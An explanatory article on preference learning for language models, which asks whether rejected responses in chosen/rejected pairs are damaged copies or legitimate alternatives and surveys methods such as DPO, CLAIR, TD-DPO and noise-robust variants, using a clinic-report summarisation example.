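# Rejected responses in preference learning: degraded copies or genuine alternatives

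## How models are trained on chosen and rejected responses

Preference learning is a stage of training in which a language model learns from comparisons. A person or another model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training shifts the language model towards this chosen response and away from the other, rejected one. The method became widely known in 2022 through OpenAI's InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and developers still use it on most chat models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), lists it as one of three kinds of training that follow pretraining. The other two are supervised fine-tuning, which usually comes before preference learning, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

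### The model before any comparison

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For any prompt x, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses y, written π(y | x), and it answers a user by sampling from this distribution. The probabilities sum to one, so training cannot make some responses more likely without making others less likely. The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

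Pretraining on web text teaches a model to predict likely continuations, which need not be answers. In Lambert's example, a pretrained model asked for the capital of France may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" Supervised fine-tuning addresses this by training the model to imitate good responses. People or stronger models write a response y to each prompt x, and training raises the probability of that response by lowering the loss −log π(y | x). InstructGPT used about 13,000 such prompts, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

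Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, pointed out that the imitation loss does not distinguish between important errors, such as an invented fact, and unimportant ones, such as the wrong pick from a set of synonyms. Imitation also requires someone who can write a good response, and it is usually easier to tell which of two responses is better than to write one. Preference learning therefore uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response.

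### Rewards and the Bradley-Terry model

Most methods turn comparisons into numbers by supposing that every response has a reward, a single number standing for how good it is for its prompt, and that judges choose between responses with some randomness. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, makes the chance of one response beating another depend only on the difference of their rewards:

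```
P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))
             = 1 / (1 + e^-(r(A) - r(B)))
```

If response A has a reward of 2 and response B a reward of 1, the gap is 1 and A wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^-1), or about 73 per cent. B still wins about 27 per cent of the time. With a gap of zero, each response has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and with a gap of 3, the better one wins about 95 per cent of the time. Only the gap matters, so rewards of 102 and 101, or of −7 and −8, also give 73 per cent.

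Nobody observes these rewards, so the classic pipeline trains a second network, the reward model, to estimate them. The trainers take the language model after supervised fine-tuning, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and fit it to the recorded choices. The loss on a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the judge's choice. It is 0.31 when the chosen response's reward is 1 higher than the rejected response's, and 1.31 when it is 1 lower. Each update pushes the chosen response's reward up and the rejected response's reward down with equal force, and pushes harder the more the current rewards contradict the label.

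A response is "rejected" only within a particular comparison, so the same text can be rejected in one pair and chosen in another. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes how labelers for InstructGPT ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, and how the researchers split each ranking into all its pairs. A ranking of nine responses makes 36 pairs, and the third-place response is rejected in two of them and chosen in six.

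### From pairs to a trained policy

With a reward model in hand, reinforcement learning can begin. The policy writes responses to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (usually one named PPO) makes high-scoring responses likelier. Without some restraint the policy would drift towards odd texts that the reward model happens to overrate. The trainers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and charge the policy for moving away from it:

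```
score = r(x, y) - beta * log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )
```

Beta scales the penalty for moving away from the reference model. If the policy has made a response ten times as likely as it is under the reference model, the response's score falls by 2.3 times beta. Stiennon and colleagues use this penalty to help keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

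In this pipeline, only the reward model trains on the pairs. The policy trains on fresh samples of its own, and a rejected response affects the policy indirectly, because the reward model learns to give lower scores to samples that resemble that response.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that uses no separate reward model and draws no samples during training. Under the penalised objective above, the log-ratio of the best policy to the reference model, times beta, can stand in for the reward.Substituting this expression, with the policy being trained, into the Bradley-Terry loss lets a stored pair train the policy directly. The update is meant to raise the probability of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one, and it is larger when the policy currently ranks the two in the wrong order. Because training now directly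 pushes down the probability of the rejected response, it matters much more what kind of text that response is.

Lambert finds that reinforcement learning slightly outperforms DPO in most comparisons, but that developers keep using DPO because it is simple and takes little compute. KTO, a related method, trains on single responses labeled good or bad instead of pairs.

### Where pairs come from

The losses are the same whatever the origin of the two responses. There are four common origins:

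- Two samples from one model. The trainers prompt a model several times and a person or a judging model compares the results. This is the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues outline for DPO. In a common variant the trainers draw about five samples and keep the ones with the highest and lowest reward.
- Samples from different models. For Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the developers collected answers from a pool of 22 models and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate them, as *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) recounts. The top-rated answer became the chosen response. Other developers skip the judge and let the stronger model win every time.
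- A repaired response. An editor, human or machine, improves a response, and the improved version becomes the chosen one. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, cite work in which a "response improver" polishes the current model's own output for this purpose.
- A damaged response. In *SeaPO* (2025) a model injects errors of specified types into correct answers, and the spoiled answers become the rejected responses. The medical pipeline in *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) rewrites responses in both directions, degrading strengths in some and correcting weaknesses in others.

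Pairing responses from a strong model with responses from a weak one, without a judge, is current practice. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a later model from the same institute, takes chosen responses from Qwen 3 32B and rejected ones from Qwen 3 0.6B, which is about one fiftieth the size, and leaves the rejected responses unfiltered. These pairs make up half of Olmo 3's DPO data, by the count in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, and a language model judged the rest.

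In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) make the case for the shortcut. They kept Tülu 3's prompts and 8-billion-parameter starting model, but took every chosen response from a 3-billion-parameter model and every rejected response from a 1.5-billion-parameter model in the same family. They knew that the smaller model would sometimes write the better answer. The resulting model still matched Tülu 3's average score on 11 benchmarks.

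Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, got a much worse result from the same idea. They sampled one response from Gemma-2-9B and one from Mistral-7B for each prompt, and labelled the pairs twice. In one version a reward model picked the winner, and it sided with Gemma about 70 per cent of the time. In the other version Gemma always won. The texts were identical, so the two datasets differed only in the labels of roughly three pairs in ten. A small Llama model started with a win rate of 14.2 per cent on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's. Training on the judged pairs took it to 20.0, and training on the fixed labels took it down to 10.3. Pairs that the Llama model had sampled from itself did better than either, at 22.8. (The damage was not uniform: on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, the fixed labels left the same model better than it started.)

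Differences in style are one likely reason these findings are hard to reconcile. Huang and Goyal found consistent differences between their two sources, such as more emojis in Gemma's responses, and the trained models learned them. Geng and colleagues paired responses from models in the same family, which presumably write more alike, so quality made up more of the difference between the two responses. They also mostly measured knowledge, reasoning and coding, where emojis matter little. If this explanation is right, a model learns from every difference between the chosen and rejected responses, including those unrelated to quality.

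### What a pair records and what it leaves out

A pair records that one response lost to another, for this prompt, with this judge.

The prompt matters because a well-written response can be rejected for breaking one of its instructions. Lambert describes a standard way to build pairs for instruction-following. In one example, the prompt is to write a poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g. The chosen poem comes from a model given the whole prompt. The rejected poem, which may be decent, comes from a model given the prompt without the rule about the letter.

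The choice of judge affects the labels because judges often disagree. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, and the researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation study did so 73 per cent of the time. At those rates, replacing one judge with another would reverse about one label in four. Judging models have preferences too. *How Language Models Learn Taste* reports that DPO on Tülu 3's data moved the model's choice of brands 8 points towards GPT-4o's favourites (90 per cent interval 2 to 14), although the data contains almost no brand names.

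Some annotators may have no preference to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often give an answer because the task requires one, as respondents to opinion surveys do. When they removed the least consistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Their concern is with questions of value, and they accept that comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse response are probably sound.

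A preference pair shows which response is better, but not whether either is good. Both may be right or both wrong. Under the Bradley-Terry model, more data does not help with this because, as Rafailov and colleagues note, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change any predicted preference. The builders of a reward model therefore have to set any zero point themselves. InstructGPT's builders shifted the reward scale so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

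In an experiment by Geng and colleagues, DPO trained a model to move in the direction that separated chosen from rejected responses, but the pairs set no limit on how far it should go. The experiment used a Llama model that averaged 5.9 bold section headings per response, and pairs in which the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two. Supervised fine-tuning on the three-heading responses lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on the pairs raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 1.1.

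The training data usually also leaves out how much better the chosen response is. Anthropic's early annotators rated their preference on an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other, but the researchers reduced each rating to a binary label before training the reward model. The Bradley-Terry model can estimate the gap in score between two responses from repeated comparisons. For example, if one response wins 73 of 100 comparisons, the estimated gap is about 1. A single comparison is compatible with any gap, including one in favour of the rejected response.

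The pair also doesn't record why a response was rejected. A judge may have rejected it for a false claim, its length or a cold tone, and the label is the same in each case. Annotators can interpret even a written criterion differently. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third.

A rejected response may be a spoiled version of a good answer or a coherent answer that happened to lose the comparison. Which does training on pairs assume, and how does a wrong assumption affect the model and the people it serves?

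## Two readings of a rejected response

A rejected response is a degraded copy if it is the chosen response, or an equally good one, with something damaged. Someone or something has altered a number, dropped a step or garbled a sentence, and no plausible request or reader would favour the result. The difference between the two members of the pair is then a defect. A rejected response is a genuine alternative if it is a coherent behaviour in its own right. It comes from a different intention, style, policy or set of values, and it lost this comparison. In symbols:

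```
degraded copy:        y_rejected = damage(g)
genuine alternative:  y_rejected ~ π(y | x, z'),  while  y_chosen ~ π(y | x, z)
```

Here g is a good response to the prompt x, z is the intention, style or set of values behind the chosen response, and z' is a different one. The sign ~ means "sampled from".

A response can be a degraded copy even if no better draft ever existed. Olmo 3's rejected responses, for example, come from a very small model, which may write a muddled answer from the start. That answer still counts as a degraded copy if fixing its faults would produce a good answer and nobody would have wanted the faults. Editing can also produce a genuine alternative, such as a chatty version of a formal letter. The definitions therefore depend on which requests and readers a text could serve, and the way someone produced it is only a clue to that.

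If a rejected response contains a defect, that defect is worth avoiding under every prompt, but a genuine alternative may be worth avoiding only under this prompt or for this reader. A model that learns to avoid the alternative everywhere loses a useful option.

### Five summaries of a clinic report

Suppose a user asks for a two-bullet summary of a clinic's annual report. According to the report, the average wait for an appointment rose from 8 days to 12, against a target of 10, and costs rose 5 per cent because the clinic relied on agency nurses. A judge sees five summaries:

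- **A** is accurate and leads with waiting times. Its first bullet is "The average wait rose to 12 days, missing the 10-day target", and its second is "Costs rose 5 per cent because of agency nurses".
- **B** is A with "12 days" changed to "21 days".
- **C** gives the same facts as A, but in a paragraph.
- **D** has A's two bullets in the opposite order, so it leads with costs.
- **E** is fluent and in two bullets: "Patients saw our dedicated team after an average of just 12 days" and "We invested 5 per cent more in care". The numbers are right, but the wording hides the longer wait, the missed target and the reason for the extra spending.

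If the judge prefers A every time, the dataset gains four pairs with A as the chosen response, and the labels don't distinguish them. Yet B is a degraded copy, while C is right for another request and D is right for other readers, such as a funder who mainly wants to know about the budget.

E is also a genuine alternative, since it competently pursues an aim of its own. It is coherent, meaning that it fits together as a text and serves some recognisable purpose. Trainers should still reject it because it is not acceptable, or good enough to give for this prompt.

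Some researchers already measure the two properties separately. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) concerns models that give harmful answers well outside the subject of their fine-tuning. A judging model gives each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for alignment with human values and one for coherency. An answer counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherency, which excludes gibberish.

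*TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a real counterpart to E. It trains models to hold therapeutic conversations with autistic children. When a child answers wrongly, the therapist should stay neutral and repeat or simplify the instruction. Existing models tend to agree with the child or offer warm reassurance. Such a reply might be merely polite in casual conversation, but in therapy it can reinforce the wrong answer.

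### Three tests

**Would the response be better than the chosen one for a similar prompt?** C would be better than A if the user had asked for a paragraph. The substitute prompt has to be one that people might plausibly send. Otherwise B would pass this test too, because somebody could ask for a summary with a wrong number in it. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reuses some rejected responses as chosen ones for other prompts, and adds two sensible rules. The new prompt may not call for false content, and it may not simply delete the instruction that the response broke. Deleting the instruction about bullets would only make C as good as A.

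**Would other informed judges pick it for the same prompt?** The funder might pick D. The judges must be informed because someone who hasn't opened the report could easily pick B. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that annotators disagreed on 39 per cent of the pairs in one dataset and 24 per cent in another. In samples of the disputed pairs, errors in a response contributed to 14 per cent of the disagreements in the first dataset and 24 per cent in the second. The most common cause in both was that annotators wanted responses of different lengths.

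A response can lose to an excellent one and still be good enough that informed judges would accept it if they saw it alone. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore asked participants to rate each response as acceptable or not, without requiring them to pick a winner.

| Summary | Wins under a nearby prompt? | Picked by other informed judges? | Accepted alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
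| B | No | No | No |
| C | Yes, if the user wants a paragraph | Rarely | Only by judges who are relaxed about format |
| D | Yes, if the user wants costs first | Yes | Yes |
| E | Yes, if the user wants publicity copy | Perhaps by the clinic's managers | No |

A response is a genuine alternative if a nearby prompt would make it win or if other informed judges would pick it. Only the shown-alone test bears on whether it is acceptable, and even that test depends on who the judges are. A panel made up of the clinic's managers might accept E. The case against E rests on a norm, that a summary should not mislead its readers, and no count of preferences can supply that norm. (Wang and colleagues build a similar norm into their procedure: they screen out untruthful and unsafe responses before reusing any.)

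To run these tests, trainers have to write new prompts, recruit more judges or collect a separate rating for each response.

### Hard cases

Two refusals of the same request can look interchangeable, but people often care which one they get. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why Latinos are privileged. One response observes that Latinos, like everyone else, can experience both privilege and oppression. The other apologises and corrects the premise. Neither is a damaged version of the other, and a reasonable judge could pick either, so the loser is a genuine alternative. Choices between two refusals figured in 20 per cent of the disputed pairs sampled from one dataset and in none from the other. (They also cause trouble in training, where pushing down one refusal can lower the probability of the other.)

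A factual error is harder to classify when the writer argues from it consistently. For example, a summary might misread the wait as 21 days, point out that this is more than double the target, and conclude that the clinic is in crisis. This summary is more coherent than B, and changing one number would no longer repair it. But no truthful request calls for it, and nobody who has read the report would pick it or accept it. It is a degraded copy because it has the same aim as A and fails at it. The classification would change if the user had asked for one side of a debate, since arguing for a false position would then be the task, or if the supposed error were a matter of interpretation. Chua and colleagues give the year of Malaysia's independence as an example. Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia in 1963.

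The size of an edit is weak evidence of whether the result is a degraded copy or a genuine alternative. Adding the joke "(bring a book)" after "12 days" changes A about as little as B's wrong number does. But the result is a genuine alternative, because readers of a staff newsletter might welcome the joke and a user could easily ask for a lighter tone. Whether the response is acceptable on its own depends on the reader, and a patient waiting for test results would probably say it isn't.

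Many real responses are mixtures. A weaker model might lead with costs and also get the wait wrong, which would make its summary both D and B. Classifying each difference between the two texts is then more accurate than putting the whole response in one category.

### Wrong labels, slips and ties

Label noise is a separate problem that affects the labels but not the texts. If a software bug swaps the labels on A and B, B becomes the chosen response and A, the good summary, becomes the rejected one. Swapping the labels back repairs the data, but B is still a degraded copy.

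Annotators' slips can also cause label noise. A tired judge who overlooks the "21" and picks B produces the same wrong label as the bug. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classes inattention, unclear guidelines and mistakes as noise, which researchers can usually remove by fixing the error or the instructions. It treats disagreement from annotators' beliefs and experience as signal and recommends keeping it. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, similarly separates random variation from systematic variation, which a model can learn. By that standard, a judge who regularly puts costs first is not making a mistake by choosing D over A.

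A single label rarely reveals an annotator's slip, but related ratings from the same person sometimes do. Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who rated a mild description of animal abuse 100 for harm and a more graphic version 6. They argue that no coherent view of harm could explain both ratings. In such a case, the label is not evidence of whether the rejected response was damaged or merely different.

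In a tie, the judge has no clear preference between the responses. Both may be good, as A and D are for a reader who does not mind the order, or both may be bad, as two summaries with the same wrong number would be. If the judge must pick a winner, the other response is still recorded as rejected. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) reports that adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made translation and summarisation worse, and that variants with an explicit probability of a tie did not have this problem.

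### What "corruption" means in work on robust training

In papers on robust preference learning, "corrupted data" usually refers to swapped labels rather than degraded copies. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) is an exception, since its definition also covers tampering with the features of the items being compared. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe the usual meaning in *When Human Preferences Flip*. In their model, the annotator first judges according to a true preference, which follows the Bradley-Terry model. Something external, such as distraction or malicious editing of the data, then flips some of the labels.

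Their method, FA-DPO, gives each pair its own flip probability ε. If p is the probability that the policy's implied rewards give to the recorded order, the probability of seeing the recorded label is

```
P(recorded label) = (1 - ε) * p + ε * (1 - p)
```

and the loss is the negative logarithm of this number. Take a pair for which p is 0.3, so that the model leans against the label. Ordinary DPO pushes towards the recorded order with a weight of 0.70. FA-DPO's weight is 0.33 if ε is 0.2, and zero if ε is 0.5. If ε is 0.8 the weight is −0.20, and the update favours the rejected response. A small logistic regression estimates ε from the lengths of the two responses, how predictable they are to the model, and their implied rewards.

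Earlier methods use one flip rate for the whole dataset. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for one of them, robust DPO:

```
loss = ( (1 - ε) * L(chosen, rejected) - ε * L(rejected, chosen) ) / (1 - 2ε)
```

L is the DPO loss with the responses in the order shown. The subtraction cancels, on average, the contribution of the swapped labels. At a swap rate of 0.5, the labels carry no information and the denominator is zero.

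Flipped labels do harm, and these methods can undo much of it. Xu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on a dataset called HH Golden. With 40 per cent of the labels flipped, DPO's accuracy at ranking clean test pairs fell from 98.9 to 58.6 per cent, while FA-DPO's was 98.8 per cent. The test suited FA-DPO, because the researchers generated the flips with a logistic rule on the kind of features FA-DPO uses. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares models by their win rate against DPO trained on the original labels. With 10 per cent of labels flipped, ordinary DPO won 45.9 per cent of comparisons and the new method, RW-DPO, won 53.4 per cent. With 30 per cent flipped, DPO won 34.5 per cent and RW-DPO won 55.1 per cent.

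None of this shows whether rejected responses are damaged. A perfect correction would make every label in the clinic data favour A, but we still would not know whether D has a defect.

Correction can even make matters worse for people with minority tastes. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) sorts labels softly into three states: clean, flipped and tied. These states explicitly describe the direction of the preference, not the quality of either response. The method treats a label as probably flipped when the model's current ranking strongly contradicts it. Suppose nine readers in ten want waiting times first and one wants costs first. Once the model has learned the majority's order, the tenth reader's sincere labels look like flips, and the method may train on them in reverse.

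Cho and colleagues' own figures do not rule out this worry. When they flipped only 5 per cent of the labels, the method put about 27 per cent of its weight on the flipped state. They note that the original data may contain errors, ambiguous pairs and effects of length or style, and that the weights are not an audit of the labels. On a dataset with several human judgements per pair, the average weight on the tied state rose from 0.081 where the annotators were unanimous to 0.090 where they disagreed. This increase is in the right direction, but it is so small that it would do little to protect the tenth reader.

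### Whether any loss function assumes a defect

The common pairwise losses take in the probabilities of two texts and contain no term for how one text came from the other. Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal (2024), in *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic*, make this precise by translating losses into logical formulas. They call a response valid, roughly, if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. The rule at the core of several losses in the DPO family is that if the rejected response is valid, the chosen one must be valid too. A model that considers both A and D valid satisfies it. A stricter baseline, which adds a direct penalty on the rejected response's probability, corresponds to a different rule: the chosen response is valid and the rejected one is not. That rule excludes D, but it still does not describe D as a damaged A. (The analysis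 covers what would satisfy a loss. Training may push D much further down than the rule requires.)

The degraded-copy reading can come from the data instead. In *SeaPO*, the rejected responses are correct answers with injected errors, so they are degraded copies by construction. In the dataset from *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), by contrast, experts wrote the accepted answer in 91 per cent of the 5,386 pairs, and several models supplied the rejected ones. Because the accepted and rejected answers have different authors, they can differ in emphasis and style as well as in quality.

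*RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), which studies models that describe images, divides the difference between the chosen and rejected response into three parts: the behaviour that people truly prefer, superficial features that happen to go with it, and random variation in wording. None of these parts covers a different but legitimate aim. That is reasonable for the paper's data, in which annotators correct false statements about a picture, but it would misdescribe A and D.

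Some losses nearly make the assumption explicit. As *GAW-PO* (2026) points out, standard DPO weights every token of the rejected response equally, whether or not it caused the rejection. Yu and colleagues give extra weight to the segments that annotators corrected. Lai and colleagues go further with TD-DPO, which treats the two responses asymmetrically. It finds the text they share, then multiplies the log-probabilities of the rejected response's tokens by a weight above 1 where the texts differ and below 1 where they match. For B, this concentrates the penalty on "21", the part that caused the rejection.

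On Lai and colleagues' task, 90.9 per cent of TD-DPO's replies avoided indulging the child's mistake, averaged over three models and three sets of judgements, and TD-DPO beat DPO in every comparison. The method calls its pairs "minimal edit", but they were less like A and B than that name suggests. The chosen and rejected replies in the training set were only 37 per cent similar on average, and less so when the child had changed the subject, because the rejected reply then followed the child to a new topic. All of these differences were faults in this kind of therapy, so the loss could treat them as faults.

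The same loss would give the wrong result if applied to A and D. Its matching procedure finds the longest stretch of text they share, which is the bullet about waiting times, and then separately compares the text before it and the text after it. The bullet about costs comes after that stretch in A but before it in D, so the procedure finds no match for it. TD-DPO would therefore mark D's sentence about costs as an error and penalise it more heavily than DPO does, although the sentence is true and appears word for word in A.

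## Pairs made by damaging or repairing a response

A loss like TD-DPO can safely treat every difference between two responses as a fault only if the differences in the data really are faults. One way to get such data is to damage or repair a response and pair the two versions. The rejected response is then a degraded copy of the chosen one, provided the edit works as intended.

### Corrupted examples before preference learning

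Collobert and Weston (2008), in *A Unified Architecture for Natural Language Processing*, used damaged text to teach a neural network about words without human labels. They took short windows of text from Wikipedia and swapped the middle word for another word from a dictionary. The network, f, learned to score the real window at least 1 point above the damaged one:

```
loss = max(0, 1 - f(real window) + f(damaged window))
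```

The labels require no human annotation, because inserting a random word usually turns a sentence into nonsense. They are occasionally wrong. If "dog" replaces "cat" in "the cat slept on the sofa", the rejected window is as good as the original and counts as a genuine alternative, but this seldom happens with a large dictionary.

Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, turned a similar idea into a way of fitting probability models. They draw samples from a noise distribution whose formula they know, mix them with an equal number of real examples, and train a classifier to tell the two apart. For an example u, the classifier computes

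```
log-odds that u is real = log p_model(u) - log p_noise(u)
```

For the classifier to perform well, p_model has to approach the true distribution of the data. (DPO's log-ratio of policy to reference model has the same form.) Gutmann and Hyvärinen advise choosing noise that resembles the data. If the noise is too easy to tell from the data, the classifier can succeed without learning much about the data's structure.

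D-REX, which Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) introduced in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, makes pairs by damaging behaviour instead of text. A policy first learns to imitate a few demonstrations of a task, such as making a simulated robot run. The researchers then run this policy many times, replacing a growing share of its actions with random ones. They assume that a run with less noise is better, and train a reward model on the resulting pairs with a Bradley-Terry loss. Reinforcement learning with that reward model could produce a policy that outperformed the demonstrator, since the reward model can extrapolate beyond the cleanest runs. The assumption that less noise is better is safe as long as the imitating policy is much better than acting at random. Unlike many of a language model's rejected answers, random actions serve no aim, so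 a noisy run is hardly ever a different but competent way of doing the task.

### CLAIR and the case for small differences

The main argument for edited pairs in language models is that they isolate the reason for a rejection. Suppose a rejected summary of the clinic's report puts costs first and also wrongly gives the wait as 21 days. When it loses to summary A, the pair does not show whether the order or the number was at fault, and training pushes against both. Summary B differs from A only in having the wrong number, so the number must be the reason for its rejection. A and B form a minimal-contrast pair, which is a pair that differs only in the feature that decides the preference.

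D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, designed a method called CLAIR to produce pairs close to this ideal:

1. Sample a response from the target model, the one that the pairs will train. This becomes the rejected response.
2. Give the prompt and the response to a stronger model, and ask it to make the response clearer, more correct and more engaging while changing as little as possible.
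3. Use the revision as the chosen response.

The rejected response is therefore the model's ordinary output, and the edit repairs it. Even a careful repair can introduce differences unrelated to the error. In the paper's example, a user supplies a table of five restaurants and asks how relevant "a restaurant in Paris" is to it. The model's answer at one point counts two Paris restaurants, and the revision corrects this to three. The revision also adds a remark about Paris as a culinary capital, which the user had no obvious need for.

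The researchers compared CLAIR with three other ways of making pairs, using the same 32,000 prompts and the same target model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for all four datasets. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the revisions. In the table, word overlap is the Jaccard similarity, the share of a pair's distinct tokens that appear in both responses. Edit distance is the average number of single-character changes needed to turn one response into the other. The gains are from the best of 18 checkpoints and are in percentage points on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers, where the model started at 41.45 per cent.

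| How the pairs arise | Word overlap (%) | Edit distance | Best gain with DPO | Best gain with any loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo revises the model's response (CLAIR) | 43.1 | 1,108 | +0.55 | +7.65 (APO-zero) |
| A judge compares two samples from the model | 39.1 | 1,258 | +4.00 | +4.65 (APO-zero) |
| A judge compares responses from other models | 18.1 | 1,203 | +1.10 | +2.70 (APO-down) |
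| GPT-4 Turbo answers afresh and always wins | 24.4 | 1,607 | −5.00 | +2.45 (fine-tuning on chosen responses) |

APO-zero and APO-down are losses from the same paper. APO-zero explicitly raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, while APO-down lowers both.

The last dataset in the table is the control. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen responses in both this dataset and CLAIR, so the strength of the teacher cannot explain the difference between them. With APO-zero, training on the revisions raised the model's score by 7.65 points, while training on the fresh answers lowered it by 1.70. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone reversed the order, with a gain of 2.45 for the fresh answers and 0.65 for the revisions. GPT-4 Turbo's fresh answers were thus better to imitate than its revisions, but worse to contrast with the model's own responses. On held-out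 pairs, the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses moved in much the same way under both datasets. The models had learned to separate the pairs in both cases, but the score rose substantially only with CLAIR.

The evidence that CLAIR makes the best pairs overall is weaker. With ordinary DPO, CLAIR pairs did worse on this benchmark than pairs made by having a judge choose between two of the model's own samples. On a second set of MixEval-Hard questions, CLAIR's lead over the judged pairs shrank from 3.0 points to 0.6 when each used its best loss. On AlpacaEval, the judged pairs gained 7.6 points and CLAIR gained 5.1. The word-overlap figures also suggest that two samples from one model are almost as alike as a response and its revision. The revisions average 1,108 character edits, which is a lot for revisions meant to be minimal.

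### How developers make such pairs now

The simplest pipelines prompt a strong model to make a specific kind of mistake. *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data* (2025) gave GPT-4o clinical tasks with good outputs and had it write a "marginally wrong" version of each output, using an error type drawn at random from a list of twelve. This produced 130,852 pairs. Factual inaccuracy, logical flaws and misinterpretation produce degraded copies, but the list also includes brevity, over-verbosity and "stylistic issues". A doctor with little time may prefer the brief version, which would make it a genuine alternative that the pipeline has labelled as an error.

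In *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova and Kochmar (2026) started with existing tutors' replies to pupils who had made a mistake in mathematics, and had people compare some of them to find out what makes a reply better. They then used Claude Sonnet 4 to change one aspect of a reply at a time, improving weak replies, for example by locating the mistake, and spoiling good ones, for example by giving away the answer. Further versions improved everything at once or introduced factual errors. Two annotators agreed with the intended order in 97 and 92 per cent of the pairs they checked.

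Some of these "defects" also depend on the situation. Under Petukhova and Kochmar's own guidelines, a reply that reveals the answer is preferable if hints have already failed.

Other developers look for mistakes that a weak model makes on its own. Hossain and Karmaker (2026), in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, train models to read two accounts of the same event and list the clauses that agree, conflict or appear in only one account. They use the faulty lists of a 1-billion-parameter model as rejected responses. If none is suitable, they slightly corrupt the correct list by removing items, adding wrong ones or swapping some out. They take the wrong items from the same two accounts so that they look plausible. Swaps are the most common change because they keep the list the same length, so the model cannot use length to tell chosen from rejected.

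*TOUMAII* (Pötzsch, Rossgoderer and colleagues, 2026) does this on a much larger scale, with about 4.5 million pairs for tool-calling, in which a model requests data or actions from other software by writing a structured command. The chosen response is a call from a successful conversation, and the rejected ones come from six small models with between 350 million and about 3 billion parameters. The researchers categorized the failures only afterwards. The smallest model mostly failed to make any call (up to 75 per cent of its rejected responses), while larger ones more often chose the right function but gave it a wrong argument. In one pair, the only difference is that the rejected call has "USD" where the tool's definition has "usd".

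The contrast in that pair is about as small as possible, but the pair also shows a limit of the filter, which checks whether a call matches the reference, not whether it works. "USD" would fail if the tool is case-sensitive and work otherwise. Pötzsch and colleagues removed 2.8 million candidate pairs whose rejected call was equivalent to the reference, and acknowledge that some of the remaining rejected calls may be valid alternatives.

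The pairs in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* are further from the ideal. Most of them pair an expert's answer with a model's. The experts had marked each rejected answer as unacceptable, so it presumably has a real defect by the standards of the Islamic ethical framework that the data represents. But an expert could write a new answer from scratch instead of repairing the model's, and the two answers then differ in many ways besides the defect.

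### Learning to recognise the author or the damage

Huang and Goyal's models learned stylistic differences between the two sources of their pairs. Models can also learn traces of the editing process. If GPT-4o rewrites every rejected response and none of the chosen ones, a model can learn to treat GPT-4o's style as a sign of rejection.

These signs are easy to find. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) compares writers by how often they use the 150 most common words and 16 features of punctuation, sentences and formatting. On that measure, every Claude, GPT and Gemini model is closest to another model from its own lab in every subject tested. In *Represented but misread* (2026), simple classifiers trained on language models' internal activations separated human from AI writing by a typical 1.35 standard deviations for short chats and 2.66 for newspaper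 text. If the scores are normally distributed, the classifiers would be right about 75 and 91 per cent of the time, respectively. However, the models did not use this information when asked directly who wrote a text, which shows that a feature can be available to a model without affecting its behaviour.

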